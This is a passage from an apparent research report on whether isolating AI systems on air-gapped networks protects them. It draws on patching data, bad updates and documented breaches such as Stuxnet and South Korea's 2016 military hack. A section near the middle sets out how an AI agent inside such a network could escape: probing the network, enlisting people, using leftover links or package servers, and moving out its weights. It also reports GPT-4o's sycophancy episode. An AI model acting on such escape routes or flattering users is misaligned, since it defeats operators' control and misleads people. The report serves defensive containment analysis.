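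A connected organisation that takes 43 days to patch gets little of the benefit its connection could bring. In the illustrative example, the delay would cause it more than 4 units of loss, compared with less than 0.3 for an isolated site that took equally long. A fair assessment of an isolated system therefore compares its patching time with the time its owner would actually have taken to patch a connected one.

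Industrial equipment is updated even more slowly, because operators usually wait for a planned shutdown before they touch a machine that runs a factory or a power station. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) followed more than 100,000 industrial devices and found that fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. The researchers could observe these devices because they were visible from the internet, so their owners faced the risks of being connected as well as the update delays of an isolated plant.

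American policy now ties patching deadlines partly to exposure. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, ordered other agencies to set their patching priorities by four factors: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. Agencies must fix flaws with the worst combination of these factors within three days (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The order lets them defer lower-risk repairs.

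This is close to the reasoning in the worked example, with exposure used in place of the probability of a breach. It has the same weakness when an AI inside the network can attack, because a machine not exposed to the public may be fully exposed to the agent running on it. Military networks need not follow these deadlines because CISA's authority covers only civilian agencies, as one of its officials told AFCEA, an association for defence communications professionals.

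### When the update is the danger

Harmful updates, the other side of the formula, have sometimes been expensive. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file for its Falcon software. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

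A delay of a few hours would have prevented all the damage. CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to run an older version of its program, but that setting did not apply to this kind of file, which helped the program detect new attacks. CrowdStrike had a reason to send these files everywhere at once, because defences against a new attack lose value with every hour of delay.

The pressure to patch quickly may be making such accidents more common. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that suggests rushed patches caused them. That July, Microsoft had fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release. If vendors test each patch less because they have so many to issue, P_bad on day 0 rises, and waiting becomes more attractive for anyone who can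 tolerate the delay.

A deliberately poisoned update is harder to handle because its maker wants it to go unnoticed. In 2020 attackers whom the American government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed the poisoned updates. They went out from March, and the attack became public only in December, so neither of the delays that Beattie and colleagues recommended would have helped. Checking the updates' origin wouldn't have helped either, because they carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature.

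Isolation would have given better protection than delay in that case, because the backdoor had to get instructions from the attackers' servers and could not have reached them from a network with no outgoing route. But a poisoned update written to destroy data on a set date could still work on an isolated network, because it needs no instructions.

Attacks on public software packages are usually discovered much sooner. In September 2025 an attacker took over the account of a developer who maintained several very popular JavaScript packages and used it to publish malicious versions. Other developers spotted them within hours. Later that month a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 packages by stealing their maintainers' credentials. State-backed and criminal groups know that AI developers depend heavily on public packages. Google's threat researchers described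 supply-chain attacks aimed at AI software in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

These attacks have revived the argument for waiting. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), the security engineer William Woodruff proposed that developers refuse any package version until it has been public for a set period, perhaps a week. Of the ten recent attacks he examined, eight were discovered less than a week after the malicious release. Ten cases chosen from well-known incidents can't give a reliable rate, and attackers could respond by making their code lie dormant for longer. But waiting also adds little risk. Most new package versions add features or fix minor faults that attackers can't use, so keeping the old version hardly raises P_breach. The argument doesn't extend to a version that repairs a flaw attackers are already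 using, and a sensible cooldown rule needs an exception for it.

Beattie and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their advice to wait would become much less effective if everybody followed it, because nobody would be trying the updates. Woodruff answers that security companies find most of these attacks by scanning new packages as they appear, so discovery does not depend on victims. This is persuasive for malicious code that a scanner can recognise, but less so for a fault that appears only in use, like CrowdStrike's.

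An isolated site gets some of this protection automatically. If it copies the public package collection inward once a fortnight, many bad versions will have appeared and been removed before the copy. The copy could still include one that appeared an hour earlier, though, so setting a minimum age for packages is safer than relying on a slow schedule. The site also has to remove anything that outsiders later find to be malicious, so it needs prompt warnings even if it delays packages.

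### Faults and staleness in the model

A new version of an AI model can also be a bad update, sometimes because of how it behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that its automated tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

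Because the service was connected, OpenAI heard from a great many users within days and could replace the model for all of them at once. A customer running an isolated copy would have had fewer people to notice the change and, unless the site had kept the old weights, would have needed someone to bring them back in. But a customer who waited ten days before adopting any new model would never have installed this one. An isolated site can get much of the benefit of public testing without a live connection if it keeps its previous model and waits for outside reports on the next one.

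Late updates leave a model with older knowledge, and the age of that knowledge can be hard to establish. Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested models on successive versions of the same documents and found that the effective cutoff often differed from the stated one, partly because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old material. An operator who relies on the stated date may therefore underestimate how out of date a model is on a particular subject.

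Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated questions from each day's news and asked models to predict the outcomes of events. Accuracy fell as the time between the models' training data and the events grew. Letting the models look up news articles could improve their predictions, but accuracy still declined over time.

Forecasting the news is a demanding test, but it is close to an intelligence analyst's work. On this evidence, an isolated model's forecasts would get worse until someone replaced it with a newer one, even if it could consult recent documents.

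## Documented breaches of isolated networks

Slow updates are acceptable for an isolated system only if intruders rarely cross its boundary, and some have crossed it. The broadest survey of how they did so is *Jumping the air gap*, a white paper by the Slovak security company ESET (2021). It compares the 17 malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) then publicly known to target air-gapped networks.

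### What ESET's survey counted

All 17 frameworks were used for espionage, attacked Windows computers, and relied on USB drives to carry data across the air gap. Stuxnet is best known for sabotage, but it also collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*. ESET concluded that "advanced persistent threat" groups built all 17. These groups are well-resourced, usually work for a state, and pursue chosen targets over long periods.

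Most of the frameworks depended on an internet-connected computer outside the isolated network. The attackers infected that computer by ordinary means, such as an email attachment, and the malware copied itself to a USB drive when someone plugged one in. The drive carried the malware in when the person used it on the isolated network, and carried stolen files out when the person brought it back. A few involved no internet-connected computer and apparently needed a collaborator on site.

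About half of the malware frameworks could only send data out of the isolated network. Their operators could not update the malware inside or send it new instructions, so the air gap left the attackers' software out of date too.

ESET counted malware only if it had an offline, covert way of communicating between the isolated system and the attacker. This rule excludes intruders who find a network connection that should not exist, harmful updates that don't need to communicate with the attacker, and employees who copy files out. The 2016 theft from South Korea's military, for example, is not among the 17 because the intruders came in over a network. The survey therefore shows that USB drives were the usual medium for offline communication across an air gap, but not that they are the main way isolated networks fail.

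The 17 frameworks also cannot be counted as 17 breaches. ESET knew three of them only from Vault 7, a set of leaked CIA documents, and never found a sample in use. Trend Micro, a security company, found attackers using another framework against the physically isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries, and also saw targets among military hospitals and a national bank.

The finding about Windows may have little relevance to AI developers, whose large computing clusters mostly run Linux. ESET found no disclosed attack that used the exotic signalling methods shown in laboratories, and none of the cases below, from its 2024 report and from 2025 and 2026, used them either.

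### Cases disclosed since the survey

In October 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had built two toolsets in five years for reaching air-gapped systems. ESET found the older one at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where it had been in use since at least August 2019. The group used the newer one against a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET could not link the group to a particular state.

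The embassy attack again relied on USB drives moving between connected and isolated computers. ESET thinks a user probably started the malware on the isolated computer by opening what looked like an ordinary folder. It inferred part of this account from similar tools, because it never found the program it believes copied the malware onto the drives or the one that must have collected files from the isolated computer. It also does not know how the attackers first got into the embassy's connected machines.

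North Korean attackers have since built tools of the same kind. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The malware used removable drives to pass commands and data between connected and isolated Windows computers. Park does not name any isolated network that the malware breached, so the report is evidence only of what the attackers could do and were trying to do.

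Two other recent cases involved network connections. In July 2025 the incident-response company Sygnia described a group it called Fire Ant, which had reached parts of victims' networks thought to be isolated. In June 2026 it disclosed Operation Highland, in which a group linked to China stayed inside critical infrastructure networks for up to ten years. According to ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026), the group broke into internet-facing systems and used them to reach networks with no direct internet connection. The advice to defenders in SecurityBrief UK's report indicates that the intruders also tampered with a kind of login software used on Linux.

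The Highland networks had no air gap by Shirey's definition, because a chain of connections led to them from outside. Their owners may have relied on the separation anyway. An attacker needs only one working path, and a network diagram with no direct line to the internet can still contain several indirect ones.

### The US military's classified networks, 2008

In the autumn of 2008, a worm called agent.btz spread through American military networks. The worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, got in when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a military computer. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, officially disclosed the episode two years later and called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Daniel (2010) reported it for the Pentagon's news service in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*.

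In later remarks published by the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, Lynn said that someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to transfer data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, he said, the department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

The Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove a worm from its networks, and banned thumb drives and similar devices from November 2008 to February 2010. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) attributes the disruption mainly to the military's inability to cope with even a minor threat. General Kevin Chilton, head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, and could not get an answer in over a month. Without that information, the military could not know which computers lacked a patch. It later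 made patching and security training mandatory, and brought forward a system for detecting threats on individual computers.

Who planted the worm and how much harm it did are disputed. Lynn said a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. Officers who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that they had never established who was responsible or whether any information had got out. The worm was a variant of a three-year-old program whose family the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. The secret networks also had only minimal connections to the internet, so the worm would have had difficulty sending information out. Their isolation may well have prevented a leak even though it did not prevent the infection.

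A ban on USB drives works against a worm that spreads on them, but it also stops people from moving files for good reasons. ESET calls removing or disabling every USB port on an isolated network the ultimate protection, but accepts that some organisations could not work that way.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. Investigative journalists attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged a role. A Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, at least a year after its release. The malware spread among Windows computers until it reached the ones engineers used to program industrial equipment. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal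 readings.

Exactly how Stuxnet entered the Natanz plant remains uncertain. Symantec traced the infections it could study to five organisations in Iran, which the security company Kaspersky later identified as businesses involved in industrial equipment and control systems. This suggests that the attackers relied on contractors, who had legitimate reasons to bring drives and engineering files into the plant. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get an early version inside.

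The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. It based the estimate on international inspectors' reports and considered Stuxnet a plausible cause. Iran kept enriching uranium throughout. In August 2010 Microsoft patched the main flaw that let Stuxnet spread by USB drive.

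Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. Researchers disagree about whether it spread from Natanz or from the contractors.

### South Korea's military network, 2016

South Korea's military keeps its internal network, or intranet, separate from its internet-connected computers. In 2016 intruders got into both. The fullest account of their route came from a later civil court case, which Choi reported in *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*. Military prosecutors concluded that the attackers first hacked the company that supplied the military's antivirus software, where they collected security certificates and the software's source code. They then broke into the defence ministry's antivirus relay server, which sent updates to its internet-connected machines. At the Defence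 Integrated Data Centre, which brings together information from the army, navy and air force, they found a connection between the internet and the intranet and used it to spread malware to servers and PCs on the intranet.

*Analysis of vulnerabilities and Breaches in a network separation environment* (Choe and Lee, 2021) describes a different order of events, in which the intruders entered the intranet through the connection point and then infected PCs through the antivirus relay server, which could distribute files. Both accounts include a compromised update server and a link that should not have existed. Computers normally accept files from their antivirus server automatically, so anyone who controls that server can deliver malware to all of them. If the intranet had been properly separated, the outer server would have had no path to the machines inside.

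The ministry blamed the link on "administrative carelessness and violation of regulation", according to Softpedia's *South Korea's Military Network Hacked by North Korea*. Business Insider reported that a single computer plugged into both networks had connected them. Rhee Cheol-hee, a lawmaker on the parliament's defence committee, called it a "ridiculous mistake" and said that workers should have removed the connector as soon as they finished maintenance. If so, the link began as a convenience for the people maintaining the system.

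In October 2017 the government sued its network contractor and antivirus supplier for 5 billion won, alleging that they had connected two servers that should have been separate and had failed to report the hack after the police notified them. The Seoul Central District Court rejected the claim in 2020, though that rejection alone does not establish who connected the servers.

Officials acknowledged more damage over the following year. In October 2016 the lawmaker Kim Jin-pyo disclosed the attack on the antivirus server but thought it unlikely that secrets had leaked, because the intranet was not directly connected to that server (Security Affairs, *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month*). In December the ministry confirmed that the intruders had compromised some classified material, after military officials had first played down the reports (Stars and Stripes, *N. Korea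 suspected of hacking S. Korean military's cyber command*, 2016). Arab Times reported that the malware had infected 3,200 computers, 700 of them on the intranet, and had reached the defence minister's own computer. Even then, investigators said that nobody had stolen the information on the data centre's server.

By spring 2017, the reported loss had grown from "some military files" to war plans, according to International Business Times' *North Korean hackers accessed 'war plans' detailing US military response to conflict*. That October, Rhee said the intruders had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, most of which the military had not yet identified.

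The 235-gigabyte figure came from Rhee, and the ministry declined to comment on it at the time, but it is often repeated as an official finding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)*, for example, states that South Korean officials "confirmed" a loss of more than 200 gigabytes. Choe and Lee put the loss at 170 gigabytes or more. The loss was certainly large, but its exact size is not public.

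South Korea attributed the attack to North Korea because some of the internet addresses traced to Shenyang, China, which North Korean hackers had used before, and the malware resembled theirs. North Korea called the accusation a "childish, slanderous ploy" (Stars and Stripes, *N. Korea denies involvement in cyberattack against South's military*, 2016). The military disconnected the antivirus server as a precaution and, according to Choe and Lee, later added traffic analysis and automatic detection of suspicious activity inside the network.

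### Update channels, workarounds and mistakes

| Case | How the intruders crossed | Kind of route |
|---|---|---|
| US military, 2008 | A drive someone used to move files to the classified network | Probably a workaround channel |
| Natanz | Probably contractors' drives or engineering files | Probably an update channel |
| South Korea, 2016 | An antivirus update server and a leftover link | Update channel and a mistake in the separation |
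| Embassy in Belarus, 2019 | Drives moving between connected and isolated computers | Unclear |
| Operation Highland | Internet-facing systems with a path inwards | Probably a mistake in the separation |

Some of these labels are uncertain. The Pentagon did not ban drives until after the 2008 infection, so the person who moved the files may have broken no rule. The embassy staff may have had permission to carry drives across, or may have done it for convenience. The owners of the Highland networks may have known about the indirect paths and accepted the risk.

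In all five cases, though, the intruders used something that already crossed the boundary. Choe and Lee draw a similar conclusion from South Korean incidents. They write that connection points are unavoidable because organisations have to move data between their internal networks and the internet, and that attackers use these points. They consider this a failure of management more than of technology, and recommend frequent checks of every connection point. The advice is sensible, but it implies that the separation lasts only as long as somebody keeps checking those points.

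### How far old software helped

More than three quarters of the frameworks in ESET's survey used malicious shortcut files or autorun, a Windows feature that started a program when someone plugged in a drive. Over ten years Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handled shortcuts. An isolated network that missed those patches remained vulnerable to tools that no longer worked on an up-to-date machine. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the research, said in ESET's announcement that an air gap doesn't stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

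The survey doesn't show how many attacks timely patching would have prevented. Its figure for shortcuts and autorun combines flaws that already had a patch, flaws that did not, and a feature working as designed. Stuxnet used the shortcut flaw and several others as zero-days, so a fully patched plant would still have been vulnerable. It also used a flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2008, which would have helped it spread among machines without that patch.

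The 2008 worm depended on autorun, and administrators could have stopped it by switching that setting off, without a new patch. In February 2011 Microsoft began distributing an update that turned autorun off for USB drives on older versions of Windows, but isolated computers did not get the update until someone brought it in.

Prompt updating might not have helped in South Korea. Kim said that the attackers had exploited a weakness in the antivirus relay server, but it is unclear whether a patch existed. The attackers had already broken into the company that made the software, and installing updates promptly does not protect a network when an update is itself malicious.

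### Breaches that never enter the record

These cases cannot supply the probability of a breach, which anyone weighing isolation against fast updates would most like to know. The number of breaches on the public record is roughly

**public breaches = N × p × q**

where N is the number of isolated networks, p is the share that intruders have breached, and q is the share of those breaches that become public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 10,000 such networks and 20 public breaches. If one breach in ten becomes public, intruders have breached 200 networks, or 2%. If only one in a hundred does, the figure is 2,000, or 20%. Nobody knows N or q, so the same record fits a boundary that nearly always holds and one that fails quite often.

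There are good reasons to think q is low. Security companies discover new malware largely through reports that their products send back automatically, and ESET points out that products on air-gapped networks send none. Antivirus software on those networks may also be too old to recognise an intruder. SecurityWeek mentions this as one possible reason why most of the frameworks seemed to become inactive soon after researchers exposed them, though the attackers may have stopped using them.

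Discovery can take many years. One framework dates from 2005, but researchers did not describe it publicly until 2014, and the Highland intruders stayed hidden for about a decade. The record is therefore probably least complete for recent years. Governments may also keep a breach secret after they find it. The Pentagon, for example, did not officially acknowledge its breach until 2010.

Records of failed attacks are rarer still. South Korea's defence ministry counted 9,533 attempts from abroad to hack its information systems in 2019 and knew of none that succeeded, according to Asia Economy's *Hackers Targeting Military Secrets... Majority from Chinese IP Addresses*. That is encouraging, but most of those attempts may have been crude, and the ministry could count only the ones it noticed.

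Documented breaches suggest that air gaps discourage ordinary criminals, who have easier targets elsewhere. ESET found that attacking isolated networks takes far more resources than attacking connected systems, and that only advanced groups had built frameworks for it. VPNCentral's *Advanced Crypto Mining Malware Targets Air-Gapped Systems* describes a possible exception, a criminal program that spreads by USB drive and mines cryptocurrency on victims' computers. But a machine with no connection cannot send the proceeds to anyone, so any infection of isolated machines was probably incidental.

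This is little comfort to owners of valuable model weights, who have to worry about states in particular. The number of capable attackers may also grow. A feature on Operation Highland (Assured, 2026) suggests that AI is spreading expertise that only the most advanced groups used to have.

### Why an AI inside is a different case

Breaches by outside attackers are an imperfect guide to whether an AI could escape an isolated network, because most of the effort in these cases went into getting in. An AI agent starts inside, so in this respect it is more like an employee who leaks secrets, though it may have narrower access.

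The attackers also had trouble controlling their malware once it was inside. They could send no further instructions to half of the frameworks ESET studied, and most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. This would hinder a capable AI much less, because it could examine the network and change its plan without outside instructions. It could also ask people for help directly, since its job is usually to answer them, whereas the embassy attackers had to wait for someone to open a malicious folder.

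Other differences favour the defenders. The spies could go undetected for years, but operators know that the AI is present and can record its commands, restrict its tools or shut it down. The South Korean intruders took documents, while an AI trying to copy itself out would have to move its weights, which are much larger. An AI may also have no motive to cross the boundary, whereas every spy in these cases had one.

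Evidence of where boundaries fail is therefore more useful here than estimates of how often they fail. Anyone who can reach a leftover link or a badly protected update server can exploit it, from inside the network or outside. The South Korean attackers had to hack a software company before they could take over the antivirus relay server, but an AI agent that installs its own software packages already sends requests to a comparable server in its normal work.

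## What inquiries found inside classified networks

Official inquiries have found many weaknesses that staff left in place on American classified networks, which carry secret government information and are kept apart from the public internet. An intruder who gets into such a network can use these weaknesses, and so can an AI running inside it. Agencies have begun to run AI models on these networks.

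Isolation does not cause every fault in an isolated network. One test is whether the fault would probably disappear if the same people ran the same network with an internet connection. A connection would probably end the wait for someone to carry a patch across but not stop colleagues from sharing an administrator's password.

### Old flaws at missile defence sites

*Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), a report by the Pentagon's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined classified networks at five of the 104 sites that managed technical information about America's missile defences. Auditors visited the sites and compared two scans of each network from the first half of 2018 to see which known flaws staff had left unfixed.

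Three of the five sites had not consistently dealt with their security flaws. In April 2018 the auditors found critical flaws that dated from 2016, 2013 and, in one case, 1990. On another network, an official alert required staff to fix a flaw or plan its repair by June 2017, but they had done neither by July 2018. One organisation's own rule allowed seven days to deal with a critical flaw and 30 days for a high-severity one.

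Someone first identified the flaw in 1990, which may have been long before it appeared on that network. Redactions hide what the flaw was, so it could have been an unsafe setting that needed no patch. Even so, a scan detected it in January and it was still there in April.

Slow transfer across the boundary explains little of this. The rules let a site leave a flaw open if it recorded a plan to fix it. The three failing sites had left flaws out of their plans, and their staff could not explain why. A fourth site also had unrepaired flaws of medium and low severity, but it planned to fix them by July 2019, and the auditors accepted that. The fifth had fixed every flaw that could affect its security. These last two sites also ran classified networks, so isolation alone cannot account for the failures at the other three.

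A written plan also helps to distinguish a considered delay from neglect. The cost model of Beattie and colleagues implies that an isolated site can have good reasons to wait before applying a patch, but the site's staff should be able to give those reasons.

### Queues, budgets and old equipment

For several other faults, officials did give the auditors a reason.

| Fault | Reason officials gave | Would an internet connection have helped? |
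|---|---|---|
| Lab users logged in with only a password | Waits of up to eight weeks for access to a network | Probably not |
| One classified network had no intrusion detection | The equipment lacked capacity, and a funding request from December 2017 was still awaiting approval in September 2018 | No |
| Staff did not encrypt data on removable media | Old systems, no money for software, and officials unaware of the requirement | Partly, because people would need fewer disks |

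Most of the eight-week wait was avoidable, even though classified networks restrict who may join them. It fell to about a week after the organisation's deputy chief information officer, who had not known about it, intervened during the audit. Elsewhere the auditors found 34 users who had kept logging in with only a password well after a 14-day grace period, some for up to seven years. The administrator corrected 33 of the accounts and could not explain why nobody had done so earlier.

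Isolation contributed more clearly to the problem with removable media, because people who cannot send a file over a network have to carry it. One security manager said staff had encrypted less than 1% of the controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below the level of secret) on their removable media. Some officials said they could not record how much data people copied to disks and drives. This was eight years after the Pentagon lifted the drive ban that followed the 2008 worm. An operator who relies on an air gap but doesn't monitor the drives has little idea what is crossing it.

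### Missing staff

The same office now also uses the name DoW OIG, because the Pentagon adopted "Department of War" as a secondary name in September 2025. In June 2026, DoW OIG (2026) reviewed 12 of its own reports on classified and unclassified networks, all published since March 2019. It found recurring failures to scan for flaws, repair them and install updates on time. The department had completed 35 of the 41 recommendations in those reports, yet auditors kept finding similar problems elsewhere, so fixing one site apparently does little to prevent them at others.

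DoW OIG also warned that attackers can now target a newly known weakness within hours and that AI is speeding up the search for flaws. It urged officials to reconsider how long they allow for repairs. On an isolated network, though, the urgency depends more on who or what is already inside.

One of the 12 reports, DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026), attributes late repairs to a lack of expert staff. Between 2019 and 2021, specialists searched 29 Air Force installations for flaws in the systems that control services such as power, water and heating. When auditors visited five of the installations in 2025, some of the flaws had still not been fixed. All five lacked the expertise to fix them because people had left, posts were vacant, or existing staff were inexperienced or unqualified.

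These control systems are not classified networks, and many connected organisations also struggle to hire security specialists. But isolation probably makes a shortage worse. A company with a connected network can hire a firm to maintain it remotely, whereas a classified site usually needs people with security clearances who can come to the building. An isolated AI system would have the same staffing problem, and it would need specialists in the model as well as in the network.

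Because other organisations owned some of the systems, Air Force officials had also assumed that the specialists examined them by mistake. The officials did nothing about the flaws found there, and told most of the owners only after the auditors raised the matter. An internet connection would not have prevented that misunderstanding.

### Late safeguards at the NSA's Hawaii site

Isolated sites also need up-to-date software to monitor for misuse, and it can arrive late. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, downloaded tens of thousands of highly classified documents. The NSA had failed to install the latest anti-leak software there before he arrived, current and former officials told Reuters (*NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked*, Dawn, 2013).

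The NSA was introducing software to stop insiders from taking data, in response to a presidential order that followed the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010. Time's *NSA Didn’t Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site* reports that, according to officials, the Hawaii site lacked the bandwidth to install the software and make sure it worked.

If that explanation is right, this is an example of a stale safeguard. An ordinary office with a slow line could have fetched the software over another connection, but a classified site can use only the lines approved for it. A modest increase in the capacity of those lines might have solved the problem without opening the network to the internet.

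It is less certain that the newer software would have stopped Snowden. WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* cites a later Reuters report that a handful of employees had given him their login details. Software that attributes each download to an account might have recorded some of his downloads under his colleagues' names.

### The theft of the CIA's hacking tools

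In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the Vault 7 documents, which ESET later drew on for its survey. The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the leak the largest data loss in CIA history. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, explains that a redacted excerpt of the report became public after prosecutors used it as evidence in a court case and Wyden obtained it from the Justice Department.

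The investigators concluded that an employee had taken the data in spring 2016 from DevLAN, the network where a CIA unit developed its hacking tools. They described daily security there as "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely. The unit had no effective controls on removable media and did not restrict most of its sensitive tools to the people who needed them.

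The CIA did not realise that the data had been stolen until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The investigators said that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead, the agency might still not have known. They could not determine how much was taken, because DevLAN had no software to record what its users did. Their estimates ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes.

DevLAN complied with all the CIA's requirements at the time. The agency had been an early leader in securing its main network, but it was slow to extend monitoring to systems not connected to that network. Isolation probably contributed to the delay, since a separate network needs its own monitoring software and someone to examine the results. The investigators, however, blamed choices about resources and "cultural resistance". Individual units had for years run systems outside the central IT department's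 control, arguing that their work required special functions and speed. Their managers could decide how strictly to police themselves.

An AI agent would be hard to supervise on a network run like this. If it used a shared administrator account, nobody could reliably tell its commands from those of the account's other users, and there might be no record of what it had copied. Such a network could meet Shirey's definition of an air gap and still give its operators almost none of the evidence they would need to tell whether the AI was contained.

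The investigators had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected than the rest of the collection and, at several terabytes, harder to export. This modestly supports the idea behind Anthropic's caps on outgoing traffic, that the size of model weights helps protect them.

### Unapproved messaging

Workaround channels are harder for auditors to find because their users have a reason to keep quiet. In December 2025 the inspector general published two reports on unapproved messaging at the Pentagon.

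In the first inquiry, DoD OIG (2025) investigated the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. On 15 March 2025, he used his personal phone to send details of American strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, about two hours before the strikes began. The chat had 19 members, including a journalist. Some of the details matched an email that US Central Command had classified as secret.

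Hegseth said that he had the authority to declassify the material and had sent an unclassified summary. The investigators agreed that he had that authority but concluded that he had broken a department rule against using personal phones for official business and unapproved apps for nonpublic information.

Hegseth was in a secure room at his home, and the investigators found that he had several secure ways to give the other officials the same information, so a lack of approved tools does not explain this case. Stricter network separation would not have prevented it either, because anyone who can read a secret email can type its contents into a phone.

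The investigators also described a cable link at the Pentagon. Security rules kept mobile phones out of Secretary Hegseth's office suite, so at his request his communications staff connected a screen, keyboard and mouse in the office to his personal phone outside. Hegseth said he wanted to receive non-official messages more easily during the working day. His staff said the link met the security requirements, but officials had removed it by late April 2025 and the investigators could not check. It may therefore have been an approved exception rather than a workaround channel, but in either case it was built because a senior official found a restriction inconvenient.

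For the second report, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), the office reviewed seven of its earlier inquiries. Three of them blamed, at least in part, a lack of suitable approved tools:

- At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, some offices were unprepared for mass remote work, and staff turned to unauthorised video apps and their own laptops and phones.
- Regional military commands had official tools that did not meet all their needs for communicating with foreign partners.
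- In Romania, Air Force personnel who were helping to send equipment to Ukraine lacked both the approved communications equipment for the job and specific guidance on what was classified.

Two of the other inquiries gave different explanations. One attributed the misuse of phone apps to poor training and the lack of a comprehensive policy. The other concerned a director who used an unauthorised app and condoned its use by subordinates. Four of the 11 subordinates said there was a perception that people used it to avoid public-records laws and record-keeping rules. The published summaries of the remaining two inquiries, both about a command that supports Ukraine, give no cause.

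DoD OIG recommended that the department supply approved tools that are easy to use, work on mobile devices and handle information at different levels of secrecy. The department's information office replied that it already had strong tools, but conceded that they did not fully meet the commands' need to exchange unclassified messages with coalition partners. Of the 48 recommendations from the seven inquiries, 22 were still open in September 2025.

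Better tools would probably remove some workaround channels, but not those that people choose for convenience or to avoid leaving a record. The evidence is also indirect, because most of these cases involved phones and unclassified systems. It fits Arenas and colleagues' assumption that cumbersome rules lead well-intentioned people to go around them, but it doesn't show how often this happens. When DoD OIG asked for a department-wide assessment, the office responsible for intelligence and security said it could not conduct one and offered to add two questions to a survey tentatively planned for 2027.

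### Does isolation breed complacency?

Critics of isolation sometimes argue that people behind a boundary trust it so much that they neglect other safeguards, and some officials at the missile defence sites did reason this way. One data centre manager thought locked server racks were unnecessary because few people could enter the room. Staff at a lab considered a username and password enough for workstations on a classified network.

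People can also place too much trust in colleagues who have passed the same vetting. WNYC's report suggests that this trust may have made NSA employees less careful around Snowden. At one missile defence site, a visitor got in by pulling open a door whose sensors had been faulty for about four years. Neither the person she asked for directions nor the security officer at the front desk asked to see her badge.

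These examples are evidence of complacency behind boundaries, but they do not show that the boundaries caused it. Connected organisations neglect similar things. According to MeriTalk, auditors reported long-standing security deficiencies at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, in July 2026, although the department says their findings do not fully reflect its current security. DoD OIG's *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018) covered seven contractor sites that held both classified and unclassified information, and also found systemic weaknesses in controlling access and repairing flaws. The organisations in Verizon's study were slow to patch even though they had no air gap to delay them.

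The CIA case allows a better comparison because the same agency owned the main network and the separate ones, and it monitored the separate ones less closely. But the networks also had different managers, and the unit that ran DevLAN was under pressure to produce hacking tools quickly. The investigators blamed that pressure and a culture that put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. In the published excerpt, they do not mention trust in the network's isolation as a cause.

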